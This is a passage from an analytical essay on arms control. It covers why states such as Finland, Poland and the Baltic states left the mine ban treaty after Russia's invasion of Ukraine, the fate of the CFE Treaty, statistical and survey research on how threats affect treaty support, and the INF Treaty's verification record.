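Suppose *H* is 4 for both Finland and Norway, and the invasion raises *C* from 2 to 6 in Finland but only from 1 to 3 in Norway, so Finland leaves and Norway stays. The result would be the same if *C* rose to 6 in both countries and Norway valued the ban at 7. Norway differs from Finland in both ways, since its border with Russia is much shorter and it has promoted the ban for much longer, and Eide gave a reason of each kind.

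Norway stayed in the mine ban, so a border with Russia and the shock of the invasion were not enough to make a member leave. The comparison can't show which of Norway's differences led it to stay. The best clue would be the advice of its military chiefs. If they asked for mines and the government refused, attachment to the ban was probably decisive. If they never wanted mines, geography and other weapons probably explain more.

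The order in which the five states withdrew somewhat supports Jervis's argument that exposed states react first. The Baltic states, which have little territory they could give up to gain time, gave notice before Finland and Poland. But the gaps were only weeks long and may only reflect how fast each parliament worked. Finland also withdrew despite being the largest of the five by area, which weakens the case that small size was decisive.

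Lebanon fits this pattern less easily. It joined the mine ban treaty during a conflict, even though Israel, its main adversary, is not a member. Mines would probably have done little against Israeli aircraft, and Lebanon has long had minefields to clear on its own territory. A security shock seems to threaten a weapons ban mainly when the banned weapon would help against the new threat.

### A treaty that did bind Russia

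The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990, set equal limits for two rival blocs, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each could keep up to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. By the end of 1995 the members had destroyed or converted over 52,000 weapons, and they went on to carry out more than 4,000 inspections.

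The treaty no longer matched Europe's alliances once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and some of its members began joining NATO. In 1999 the parties signed a revised version with limits for each country, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 President Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in the treaty in 150 days. Russia objected to NATO's refusal, to planned American bases in Romania and Bulgaria, and to the absence of any limits on the Baltic states, which had joined NATO but not the treaty. Russia was reacting to a slow shift rather than a sudden event, and partly to countries outside the treaty, just as the United States later reacted to China, which was outside the INF Treaty.

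NATO members stopped sharing data with Russia under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2011. They stayed bound by its limits after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, after Russia left the treaty's consultative group in 2015, and for 20 months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty. The United States, Britain and several others did so in 2023, and the rest followed in 2024. Belarus also suspended it in 2024, as did Ukraine and Kazakhstan in 2025. By then, only Armenia and Azerbaijan had neither left nor suspended the treaty.

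NATO members had been able to keep to the limits for so long with little sacrifice because their armies had shrunk far below the ceilings. Even so, they suspended the treaty after Russia formally withdrew, though they had not done so when it invaded Ukraine. Because they suspended their participation rather than withdrawing, they can resume it if Russia ever returns.

Norway suspended the CFE Treaty in 2024, after Russia had abandoned it, but stayed in the mine ban, which Russia had never accepted. That makes sense if Norway regards the CFE Treaty as an exchange with Russia and the mine ban as a duty to civilians. Poland's government does not accept that distinction. "Effective disarmament cannot be one-sided," it told other members of the mine ban in 2025.

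The mine ban treaty was designed to go ahead without reluctant states, and Russia did not join. In the mid-1990s, talks that required every state to agree had produced only modest limits on mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, therefore invited willing governments to write a total ban on their own, and they completed the treaty in 14 months.

William Lippert argues in *European Conventional Arms Control* (Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog) that rivals who distrust each other gain most from inspections and fixed force levels that bind both sides. He expects any settlement in Ukraine to include arms control. He may be right about what both sides need, but such limits can remain on paper long after one side stops observing them, as they did under the CFE Treaty.

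### Were they right to leave?

The military case for mines is mainly that they give defenders time. Minefields slow an attacker and push its vehicles into places where artillery and drones can hit them, which matters most to a country that an army could cross in days. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* (2026) stresses that small states with long borders need this delay. Publicly preparing to use mines may also help deter an attack, even if the state never lays them.

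The evidence from Ukraine shows less about anti-personnel mines specifically than the withdrawing states imply. Russia's fortified belt combined them with anti-vehicle mines, which the convention has never banned, and with trenches, artillery and drones. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained that nobody in Poland's debate had produced data showing that anti-personnel mines stopped Russian troops, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*. Judging their value would require knowing how much longer a barrier holds with anti-personnel mines than with anti-vehicle mines alone, and none of the three Baltic states gave that figure in its notice of withdrawal.

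Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch, and at least 84% of them were civilians. About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, so the figures are a warning about the harm mines cause, not a measure of the five withdrawals' effects. The departing states promise to use mines more responsibly. Lithuania, for example, has undertaken to fence and mark its minefields, record their locations, and start clearing them as soon as fighting stops. Those promises would be hard to keep on a moving front. By February 2026, Ukraine's authorities thought that mines and other explosives might contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country.

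Critics also fear that the exits will weaken the norm, the shared sense that decent governments do not use mines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that would let the United States use mines anywhere in the world. The order came soon after the five gave notice, but American policy on mines has swung with each change of president, so it is weak evidence that the exits are influencing other states. Other members have so far responded mildly. At their December meeting they expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained was too weak.

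The harder objection to withdrawal is that a promise never to use mines matters most in war. If states at risk leave as war comes closer, the ban mostly restrains states that had little use for mines anyway. The states that left can reply that the convention gave them the right to withdraw, and that they complied with it until their withdrawal took effect.

The ban will also restrain Finland for longer than its text requires, since replacing the mines it destroyed will take years.

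## Statistical studies: do threatened states join less often?

Finland and Poland were slow to join the mine ban, perhaps because they already feared Russia. If fear usually makes states delay joining, the same pattern should appear across many countries and treaties.

### How to measure a delay

Political scientists study such delays with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. For each year, the researcher takes only the states still outside a treaty and works out what share of them join. If that share stays constant, then

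*share joined after n years = 1 − (1 − yearly rate)ⁿ*

Suppose 10% of the remaining non-members join each year. After ten years, 65% of them will have joined (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If a threat halves the yearly rate to 5%, only 40% will have joined (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The dates when states join matter because the membership gap between calm and threatened states eventually narrows. After 30 years, 96% of the calm states and 79% of the threatened ones would be members, so simply counting members then would understate the threat's effect. Survival analysis also uses data from states that never join, since each year they stay out lowers the estimated rate of joining.

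The method also lets a state's situation change from year to year. A state that is calm for six years and threatened for four has a 57% chance of joining within the ten, only 8 percentage points lower than a state that is calm throughout. A short-lived threat can therefore halve the rate of joining while it lasts but have little effect on how many states have joined by the end of the period.

### Mines, cluster bombs and nuclear weapons

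Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, applied this method to the mine ban, the cluster munitions ban and the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for particular weapons. When Karlas wrote, 164 of the 197 eligible states belonged to the mine ban, 125 to the 1980 convention and 110 to the cluster munitions ban.

Most earlier research credited these treaties to campaigners and like-minded governments who changed ideas about which weapons are acceptable. Karlas objects that every state was exposed to the same campaigns, so the campaigns cannot explain why only some joined. Karlas argues that democracies and states in regions where many others have ratified tend to ratify too, while an insecure external environment prevents or delays ratification. The strength of each factor depends on how much security a state would give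 up by joining the particular treaty.

Karlas also doubts that a record of armed clashes identifies every threatened state. Some governments rarely get into military disputes but want mines because they face a threat. Finland kept more than a million mines through decades of peace, and a researcher who counted only clashes would have classed it as safe.

Researchers have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than any other arms control treaty. In *Leaders and Laggards* (2004), Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar tested a wide range of economic and security motives for joining it, and whether some interact, such as whether a dangerous neighbourhood has a different effect on a state with a defence pact. According to Karlas, theirs is one of several studies which found that an alliance with the United States or the Soviet Union made a state more likely to ratify, while involvement in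 militarised disputes made it less likely. The two findings are consistent, since a state under threat can more easily give up nuclear weapons if a superpower has promised to defend it.

Karlas, however, predicts in *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction* that an insecure environment speeds up ratification of treaties on such weapons in general, the opposite of the conventional-weapons argument. Karlas set out to test this model on five treaties between 1963 and 2018. Only states that already have the weapons, or are trying to get them, should hold back. Karlas calls the claim counter-intuitive, but it makes sense for a state that could not build a nuclear bomb anyway, because it gives up little by joining and has a lot to gain if its neighbours are bound too. A threatened state gives up more by renouncing mines, which are cheap and which almost any army can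 use.

*Multilateral arms control*, by Karlas, pooled data on eight universal treaties and 205 states over the same years. Democracies joined faster, as did states whose political partners had high ratification rates, and external threats modified both patterns. If threats make states slower to join treaties on mines but quicker to join treaties on nuclear weapons, averaging across treaties could hide both effects.

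### Votes at the United Nations

Ratification doesn't always show what a government wants. Colombia supported the Arms Trade Treaty throughout the negotiations and signed it, but its Constitutional Court threw out the first attempt at ratification on procedural grounds. Ratification records also cover only treaties that exist. Risse therefore studied votes on arms control in the UN General Assembly, where nearly every state takes part every year.

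Risse and an assistant read 1,178 resolutions from the 1994 to 2017 sessions and judged whether each one strengthened or weakened arms control. A yes vote scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no vote 0 on resolutions that clearly strengthened it. The scores were reversed for the few that clearly weakened it. Risse left out about a tenth of the resolutions because they were mainly about something else. The average score was 0.939, with Japan highest at 0.980 and the United States lowest at 0.808.

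Risse (2024), in *External threats and state support for arms control*, tested two measures of threat and found no significant effect of either. The first was whether a state was in a rivalry, meaning a serious military relationship in which war is a real possibility. The second was whether it had been in a militarised dispute that year. In the dissertation behind the article, which used 135,868 votes by 169 countries, the estimated difference was −0.0009 for rivalries and +0.0004 for disputes.

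A result like this can mean that the data are too limited to reveal an effect. To check, Risse set −0.005 as the smallest effect worth noticing, equivalent to moving one step, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no, on one resolution in a hundred. The 90% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.004 to 0.002 for rivalries and from −0.002 to 0.002 for disputes. Neither interval reaches −0.005, so if threats of this kind changed votes at all on average, they changed them very little.

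Either threats do not affect support for arms control, or they raise it in some ways and lower it in others, and the effects cancel out. *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (Risse 2025) offers some evidence for the second explanation. States in a rivalry with a major power were less supportive, but only if they were not major powers themselves. If threats had no effect, it should not matter who the rival is.

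The table gives estimates from the dissertation, which counts the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and Japan as major powers.

| Threat | States voting | Difference in score | Steps per 100 resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with any state | All | −0.001 | No clear difference |
| Rivalry with a major power | Other states | −0.010 | 2 less favourable |
| Rivalry with a major power | Major powers | +0.010 | No clear difference |
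| Rivalry with a weaker state | Major powers | +0.033 | About 7 more favourable |
| Civil war | All but the United States, on conventional weapons | +0.008 | About 2 more favourable |

Major powers were more supportive when their rivals were weaker, as we would expect if they can shape treaties to bind others more tightly than themselves. But there are only seven major powers, so one or two unusual countries could produce the result.

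A simpler explanation for the lower support among weaker states is that major powers are more frightening. Risse replies that rivalry with a nuclear-armed state should then have an even larger effect, but the difference between strong and weak states was smaller when he sorted countries by nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation, though the two tests overlap a good deal because five of the seven major powers have nuclear weapons.

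I would worry more about what the models compare.

Rivalries rarely begin or end within two decades, so these studies mostly compare states that have rivals with states that do not. Iran, a rival of the United States with one of the lower scores, differs from Ireland in many ways, and Risse's controls for democracy, wealth and region can account for only some of these differences.

The American scores show how much a change of government can matter. The United States averaged 0.843 under Presidents Clinton and Obama but 0.742 under George W. Bush, from 2001 to 2008. That drop of about 0.10 is ten times the difference associated with a rivalry with a major power. The September 11 attacks fell in Bush's first year, so the timing alone cannot show whether the attacks or the change of president caused the drop. But the score recovered under Obama while the threat from terrorism continued, which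 suggests that the change of president mattered more.

Civil wars were associated with slightly more support for limits on conventional weapons, even though such limits usually restrict governments more than rebels. To find out why, Risse read 446 speeches by states with civil wars. In 122 of them, the speakers cited their own wars to justify their positions. Of those, 116 mentioned benefits of arms control, such as cutting off supplies to rebels, and 29 mentioned costs. Sri Lanka, for example, complained that a moratorium on mine exports had deprived its own forces of mines. Diplomats choose what to say in public, so the counts are weak evidence of motive, but they show that governments weighed both benefits and costs.

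### Why the results can all be true

Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than ratifying a treaty. Suppose a government rates the benefits of a treaty at 5 and the burden of its limits at 3. If a shock raises the burden to 6, the government no longer wants to ratify, but it can still vote for a nonbinding resolution praising the treaty. Risse regards this as an advantage, since governments can vote for what they really prefer. However, a government may sincerely prefer a world with fewer mines and still want to keep its own. Threats could therefore delay ratification, as Karlas argues, and leave votes almost unchanged.

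A long rivalry is also different from a shock. A state that has faced the same enemy for 30 years has had time to arm, find allies and decide which treaties it can live with. Risse's data record its rivalry the same way in the year before the enemy tests a new missile and the year after. Militarised disputes are more sudden, but the category ranges from verbal threats to war, and governments learn nothing new about their rivals from many disputes.

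Treaties also differ in which states they bind. The mine ban does not bind Russia, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty includes nearly every state that a non-nuclear member might fear. About a third of Risse's resolutions concern nuclear weapons and a sixth concern conventional ones, and most of the rest cover several kinds of weapon or none in particular. A state's support could rise for some of these resolutions and fall for others without changing its average support.

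Most of the statistical research that Risse reviews finds that threatened states spend more on their armed forces, import more arms or are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. But such states can still accept limits on arms. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers built missiles faster but also signed a test ban.

### Bargaining, ratification and survival

Threats can also affect the terms that states agree on. Lippert and Jordan Becker used the stronger side's finances, its sense of safety and the military balance to predict when it would give up some of its lead. Their predictions were right for 23 of 29 European agreements, but predicting no concessions every time would have been right for 22.

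The theory is better at predicting the rare concessions. It predicted a concession in seven cases and was right in four, whereas only about a quarter of all the agreements involved one. The wrong predictions were for the peace treaties after the First World War, the Spitsbergen Treaty and the demilitarisation of islands in the eastern Aegean. Lippert and Becker scored the conditions from historical accounts, and it is hard to judge how safe a government felt in 1920 without being influenced by what it later signed.

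Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, in *Signed but Not Sealed*, examined whether treaty design might explain why some agreements stall between signature and ratification. They used a database of 128 agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, and measured the share of signatories that had not ratified. This share had no significant relationship with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or whether a treaty had two parties or many. If anything, it was slightly smaller for treaties with more verification.

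The analysis comes from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and is best treated as preliminary. A few agreements account for most of the gap between signature and ratification, which leaves little variation to explain. One is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which has a gap of 100% because its negotiators never intended it to be ratified. The database also lists 33 Arms Trade Treaty signatories that have not ratified, while UN records now list 25.

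Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the more likely cause, but they base this on case histories and other research, not on the database, and they did not measure threat. Domestic politics and threat are also hard to separate. The invasion of Afghanistan stopped SALT II by reducing its support in the Senate, so a researcher could reasonably attribute the treaty's failure to either cause.

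Other agreements enter into force and then fail. In *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, Lippert (2024) compared 22 agreements using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that accompany success or failure. Lippert coded whether each agreement involved great-power rivals, limited national stocks of weapons, demilitarised territory, or delegated tasks to an international body. Agreements involving great-power rivals tended to fail when they limited national stocks or delegated little.

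Lippert's explanation is that great powers can shift money into weapons the limits do not cover, and that fixed limits adapt badly when alliances change. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe had both problems. But the study's four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, and its 22 cases average fewer than two per combination, so recoding a single agreement could change the findings. Great-power rivalry also lasts for decades, so it may help explain why an agreement failed but not why it failed in a particular year.

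### Few exits and hardly any measured shocks

Statistical studies can reveal little about withdrawal because states so rarely withdraw. For example, a treaty with 150 members over 25 years (3,750 member-years) might have five withdrawals, and its members might have recently suffered a shock in 5% of those member-years. We would expect 0.25 of the five withdrawals to come from recently shocked states if shocks made no difference, and about 0.48 if they doubled the risk. The actual count must be a whole number, so it could not distinguish these two cases. A very large effect would be detectable, but only if the withdrawals were independent of one another, and those from the mine ban after 2022 were not.

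States also choose which treaties to negotiate. If frightened governments keep the most demanding proposals from becoming treaties, the remaining treaties will be mild enough for them to accept, and estimates based on those treaties will understate the effect of fear. Using UN votes instead reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the states that draft resolutions usually want them to pass.

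The largest gap in these studies is that none directly measures sudden shocks. A rivalry score can miss the effect of an event like India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974, which O'Mahoney (2020) examines in *The smiling Buddha effect*. Italy, Japan and South Korea had not yet ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Italy and Japan, the test gave sceptics a new argument for delay, since the treaty had plainly not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons.

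The test also changed the policies of countries that supplied nuclear technology. President Nixon had ordered American officials in 1969 not to press other countries to ratify, and he and Henry Kissinger had secretly told Japan that they preferred it to stay out, to keep China guessing. After the test, American officials led Italy and Japan to believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel might depend on ratification. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975 and Japan in June 1976.

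A survival analysis that included the Indian test would show that these three countries joined soon afterwards. Readers might wrongly infer that they joined out of fear of India, when pressure from suppliers was a major reason. O'Mahoney does not claim that this pressure was the only cause, and Japan cared a great deal about its energy supply. Pakistan, the country with the most to fear from an Indian bomb, has never joined.

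### The study that is missing

A better study would start with a list of dated shocks, such as invasions, first weapons tests, exposed violations and broken alliances. Its compilers should not know how states later behaved towards treaties, because they would then tend to remember events that preceded famous exits. For each shock, they would record which states it threatened, whether the rival belonged to the treaty, and whether the banned weapon would have helped against the new danger. They would also need to record plans that predated the shock, since several governments had decided to leave nuclear treaties before the events they cited as reasons.

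The researchers would then compare changes over time. Suppose that before an invasion, 10% of exposed non-members and 12% of similar but distant ones join a treaty each year, and that afterwards the rates are 4% and 9%. The exposed states' rate has fallen by 6 points and the distant states' by 3, so the estimated effect of the invasion is a 3-point drop. The comparison should run for at least five years, because some of the agreements that followed the Cuban and Euromissile crises took more than four. It should also include negotiations that never produced a treaty.

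A statistical study of whether threatened states join less often would need many shocks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the joining rate from 10% to 5%, researchers would need roughly 450 state-years with a shock and 450 without. A shock that affects five non-members for two years supplies only ten state-years, so a study of one treaty would require about 45 such shocks. Pooling treaties would help, but the extra observations would not all be independent, because a frightened government may make the same choice about several treaties at once. Exits are much rarer, so case histories will probably remain the better evidence on them.

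A smaller test could use votes that Risse has already coded. Many General Assembly resolutions return every year or two with nearly the same text, and the data span Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Researchers could check whether Russia's neighbours changed their votes on these resolutions after 2014 more than distant states did.

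## Survey experiments: how threat and leaders' cues move public support

We can't observe how the Senate would have voted on SALT II if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan in late 1979, but a survey experiment can make a similar comparison on a small scale. Researchers randomly assign each respondent to read one of two short texts about a treaty, which are identical except for one fact. Any difference in support between the two groups then comes from that fact or from chance.

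The size of the sample determines how much luck can matter. Suppose 500 people read about a treaty and 62% support it, while another 500 read the same text plus a sentence about an invasion and 54% support it. The invasion seems to have cost the treaty 8 points. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

*1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 500) ≈ 0.06*

or 6 points, so the real loss is probably somewhere between 2 and 14.

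Researchers have mostly varied who proposes peace and what officials say about a treaty. The best evidence on the effect of a real shock comes from surveys taken before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Why treaties cost doves more

The saying "only Nixon could go to China" implies that voters trust hawks, who usually favour military strength, to make peace with an enemy more than they trust doves, who usually favour negotiation. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) tested this in a series of survey experiments and found that hawks do have an advantage with their own public. Respondents had more confidence in a reconciliation if a hawk pursued it, and were more likely to see that hawk as a moderate. The advantage held whether the effort succeeded or failed.

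But a treaty also has to get through the Senate. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, studied how the same suspicion works there, using a mathematical model and four case histories instead of a survey. In the model, a politician whose country spends a share *m* of its resources on the military, while its rival spends *r*, values the result at

*(1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)*

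The first part is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, and *g*, which is higher for hawks, is how much the politician cares about that competition.

Suppose both states spend 40%, an unrealistic figure that keeps the arithmetic simple, and a treaty would cut both to 30%.

| President | g | No treaty | Both sides cut | The rival cheats and stays at 40% |
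|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.6 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.39 |
| Dove | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.09 |

The hawk gains only if the rival complies. Presidents know more about the rival than most senators do, so when a hawk signs, senators can infer that the treaty is probably safe. The dove comes out ahead even if the rival cheats, because the savings are worth more to a dove than the lost advantage. Senators therefore learn nothing about the rival from a dove's signature. (An extreme hawk would sign no treaty at all, because the rival would insist on deeper cuts than such a president could accept.)

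A dovish president needs someone else to vouch for the treaty, ideally a hawkish senator who knows the subject. That senator can ask for a concession in return, usually more spending on weapons the treaty does not limit. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. Other senators can believe the endorsement even though they know about the concession, because the endorser would have demanded more if the rival were likely to cheat.

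Nixon promised a new submarine and a new bomber in 1972, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined" to take such steps anyway. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Carter conceded more to win support for SALT II. He had asked for the defence budget to grow by 3% after inflation, Senator Sam Nunn wanted at least 4 to 5%, and in December 1979 Carter announced about 4%. The contrast is sharper between George W. Bush and Obama, because their treaties had similar terms. Bush's Moscow Treaty passed with no votes against it, although Senator John Kerry complained of a "gaping hole" where the verification should have been. Obama's New START passed by 71 to 26, after he had committed about $85 billion over ten years to modernising the nuclear arsenal.

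A security shock makes senators less sure that the rival will comply, which raises the premium, meaning what a president must concede to win ratification. On this account, the invasion of Afghanistan raised the premium beyond anything Carter could have offered. A hawk would need to concede less after the same shock, but might no longer want the treaty. In the example, a hawk who becomes convinced that the rival will cheat values having no treaty at 1.40 and having one at 1.39. So we should expect hawks to sign fewer treaties after a shock but to get a larger share of them ratified. A dove who wins ratification will probably have to accept an arms build-up elsewhere.

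Four cases cannot establish this. Relations with Russia were good when the Senate considered Bush's treaty, but Russia had invaded Georgia two years before the vote on Obama's. Both doves were also Democrats, and Republicans had partisan reasons to deny them a success. Partisanship and hawkishness are interchangeable in the model, but an experiment can separate them by giving imaginary presidents of the same party different reputations for hawkishness.

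### High support from people who know little

*Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2025) combined a survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland with an experiment in the United States and Britain. The survey covered 5,002 people in September and October 2023, about nineteen months after the invasion of Ukraine. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024), more than 85% in every country wanted a new arms control treaty with Russia, and almost 90% approved of one with China. Most did not think Russia's behaviour towards Ukraine was an obstacle to negotiations.

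The American answers suggest that people hold these views lightly. In *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (2024), the same three researchers report that only 15% of their 1,000 American respondents knew what New START was about, and around half had never heard of it. Once the survey had described the treaty, 94% called it important for American security, so many of them must have formed that opinion while taking the survey. The public knew little more while the Senate was considering the treaty. A Pew survey in December 2010, which Kreps and colleagues cite, found that a majority favoured New START, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it.

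Smetana and his co-authors argue that people who know so little rely on simple ideas about arms control and take cues from politicians and experts. Their experiment in the United States and Britain tested these "elite cues". According to *Stanton Foundation*, a Charles University page about the project and its funder, some cues came from partisan experts and others from non-partisan ones.

Fear of cheating may be the easiest doubt for a treaty's opponents to exploit. When Smetana and colleagues asked Americans for the most compelling reason not to negotiate with Russia, 29% chose the risk that it would cheat. Another 22% thought Russia did not deserve talks because of its behaviour towards Ukraine or NATO countries. When the question was about China, 39% chose cheating. If these answers are a good guide, an invasion hurts a treaty more by making the rival look untrustworthy than by making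 people want to punish it.

In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested the effect of the American government's campaign against the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in an experiment with 1,219 Americans. Official messages increased opposition to the treaty's ban on possessing nuclear weapons, and worked best when they gave security reasons or criticised the treaty's institutions. The messages had little effect on people's existing dislike of the weapons. A government that wants to leave a treaty after a shock may therefore be able to build public support for leaving without making the banned weapon more popular.

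### Before and after February 2022

Onderco, Smetana and Etienne (2023), in *Hawks in the making?*, surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, respondents viewed nuclear deterrence more favourably and were more willing to see nuclear weapons used, and fewer wanted American nuclear weapons withdrawn from Europe. Because the same people answered both surveys, the change cannot come from a more hawkish sample in the second.

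*How Germans Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb* (Horovitz and Onderco, 2023) reports that 85% of Germans wanted American nuclear weapons out of the country in 2016, but by 2022 more than half wanted them to stay. Support for withdrawal must have fallen by more than 35 points, though slight differences in the questions could account for some of that.

German leaders also changed what they said. According to the same War on the Rocks article, few German politicians or officials would publicly defend the security benefits of nuclear weapons before 2022, so critics dominated the discussion. After the invasion, Germans had both a new reason for fear and new cues from their leaders. A survey that asks the same people twice can't separate the effects of these two changes, but an experiment could.

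It is less clear how long the shift lasted. June 2022 was only four months after the invasion. Horovitz and Onderco predicted in October 2023 that Germans would "probably start worrying again". By then Germany had decided to buy F-35 aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. A temporary change of opinion can have permanent effects if a government uses it to make a decision that is hard to reverse, as leaving a treaty often is.

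The University of Oklahoma has surveyed roughly 2,000 Americans in most years since 2005, including questions on arms control treaties, according to CSIS's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?*. Each survey questions different people, so the series can show when opinion changed but not who changed their mind. The university ran no surveys from 2012 to 2014, so there is no data for the year Russia seized Crimea.

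Greater support for nuclear weapons does not seem to have come at the expense of arms control. In February 2019, 83% of Americans wanted to keep arms control treaties with Russia, according to a University of Maryland survey published by Voice of the People. The figure was the same among Trump and Clinton voters. In 2023, after the invasion, about 86% of Americans wanted to negotiate a replacement for New START. The questions differed, so the small rise isn't evidence that support grew, but a collapse in support would have shown up.

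Germans could support both keeping American nuclear weapons and trading them away, because the two positions are compatible. Political Violence at a Glance's *What Europeans Think About US Nuclear Weapons* (2022) reported that German elites were less willing than the public to remove the weapons unconditionally, but that both groups supported withdrawal as part of an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia. Glaser's argument about limits on a rival would lead us to expect this. It also helps explain how a frightened country could leave the mine ban treaty, which never bound Russia, and still favour a treaty that did.

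In a survey experiment described in Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, Smetana and Onderco found that Russian public support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed much the same after the invasion. One explanation is that other Europeans learned something about Russia from the invasion, while Russians learned little about NATO. Russians may also have been careful about what they told an interviewer in wartime.

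### Who decided, and what the public wanted

| Decision | Who decided | Public opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2010 | President and Senate | Majority in favour, but 83% had heard little or nothing | Ratified, 71–26 |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | President | 83% wanted to keep having treaties with Russia | United States left |
| New START, 2026 | President | About 86% wanted to negotiate a replacement in 2023 | Expired without one |
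| American nuclear weapons in Germany, 2016 | Governments | 85% wanted them out | They stayed |

American opinion did not keep the country in these treaties. The 2019 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can favour arms control with Russia in general and still want to leave a treaty that Russia is breaking. The end of New START is harder to reconcile with what voters said they wanted. Before the treaty expired, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that campaigned to keep nuclear limits, wrote in *Risky Business* that it was up to President Trump to decide what came next.

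Voters can also influence treaty decisions through legislatures, but only to a limited extent. Hawkish specialists carried extra weight in the Senate, and most voters who favoured New START had not followed the debate. Lithuanian and Polish deputies voted overwhelmingly to leave the mine ban treaty, but the margins can't show whether they were following public opinion or leading it.

German governments kept American nuclear weapons in the country despite years of public opposition. *German public opinion on nuclear weapons*, a chapter covering 2000 to 2023, explains this as a conflict between responding to voters and acting responsibly. Another explanation is that few people choose a party because of its nuclear policy. Public opinion has probably mattered most when people organised. Smetana and colleagues credit public pressure with helping to bring about the 1963 test ban and the return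 to negotiations in the 1980s.

### An imagined threat and a real one

Survey respondents can agree that their government should negotiate without having to accept a particular number of warheads, admit foreign inspectors or explain themselves to frightened people in a border town. Most experiments present one message and measure its effect within minutes, while a real shock brings months of news in which governments, generals and opponents offer their own interpretations. Europeans already know about the war in Ukraine, so a sentence about a Russian invasion would tell them very little. An experiment there might find a small effect even though the original shock had a large one.

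The public may also respond differently from policymakers. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of threats that rely on automated nuclear systems, cites Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 pairs of experiments, in which elites and the public generally responded in the same way. Other research has found larger gaps on nuclear questions, so the study repeated its experiment on 117 British members of parliament in October 2024. Splitting them into groups of 58 and 59 could have produced a margin of error as large as 18 points on the difference between groups, so the researchers had each member judge every version. That makes better use of a small sample, but it also lets respondents see what the researchers are varying.

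None of these experiments measured how a security shock changes support for a treaty. An experiment could do this by telling half its respondents about an invasion. Within each half, some would read that the rival belongs to the treaty and obeys it, and the others that it never joined. If limits on the rival matter as Glaser and Risse think, news of the invasion should reduce support mainly among people who read that the rival never joined. The test would need a large sample because it compares two effects, each with its own error. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 12 percentage points, and reducing it to 6 would take about 4,000.

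## The inspection record: can verification keep a frightened state in?

Survey researchers can tell respondents that a rival obeys a treaty, but governments have to find out through inspections, data exchanges and their own intelligence. No system catches everything, so American officials came to ask for "effective verification". At Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, Paul Nitze defined this as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes this definition and a second test, added by Secretary of State James Baker in 1992, that inspections should also reveal patterns of small violations. The senators who rejected the test ban in 1999 wanted stricter verification than Nitze had, unless the tiny explosions they worried about would have mattered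 militarily.

Under Nitze's standard, discovering missiles late can be as bad as never discovering them. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy its SS-23 (Oka) missiles by 1 November 1989. Early in 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping SS-23s of its own, and Washington learned that three Soviet allies had them. The Soviet Union said it had handed over the 72 missiles before the treaty took effect in June 1988, so the United States had failed to notice them for at least 19 months. American negotiators had never asked about such missiles, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershings that West Germany owned. The delay did no harm because the Berlin Wall had fallen by then. If there had been a crisis a year earlier, NATO would have had no time to prepare for missiles it did not know about.

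### What follows detection

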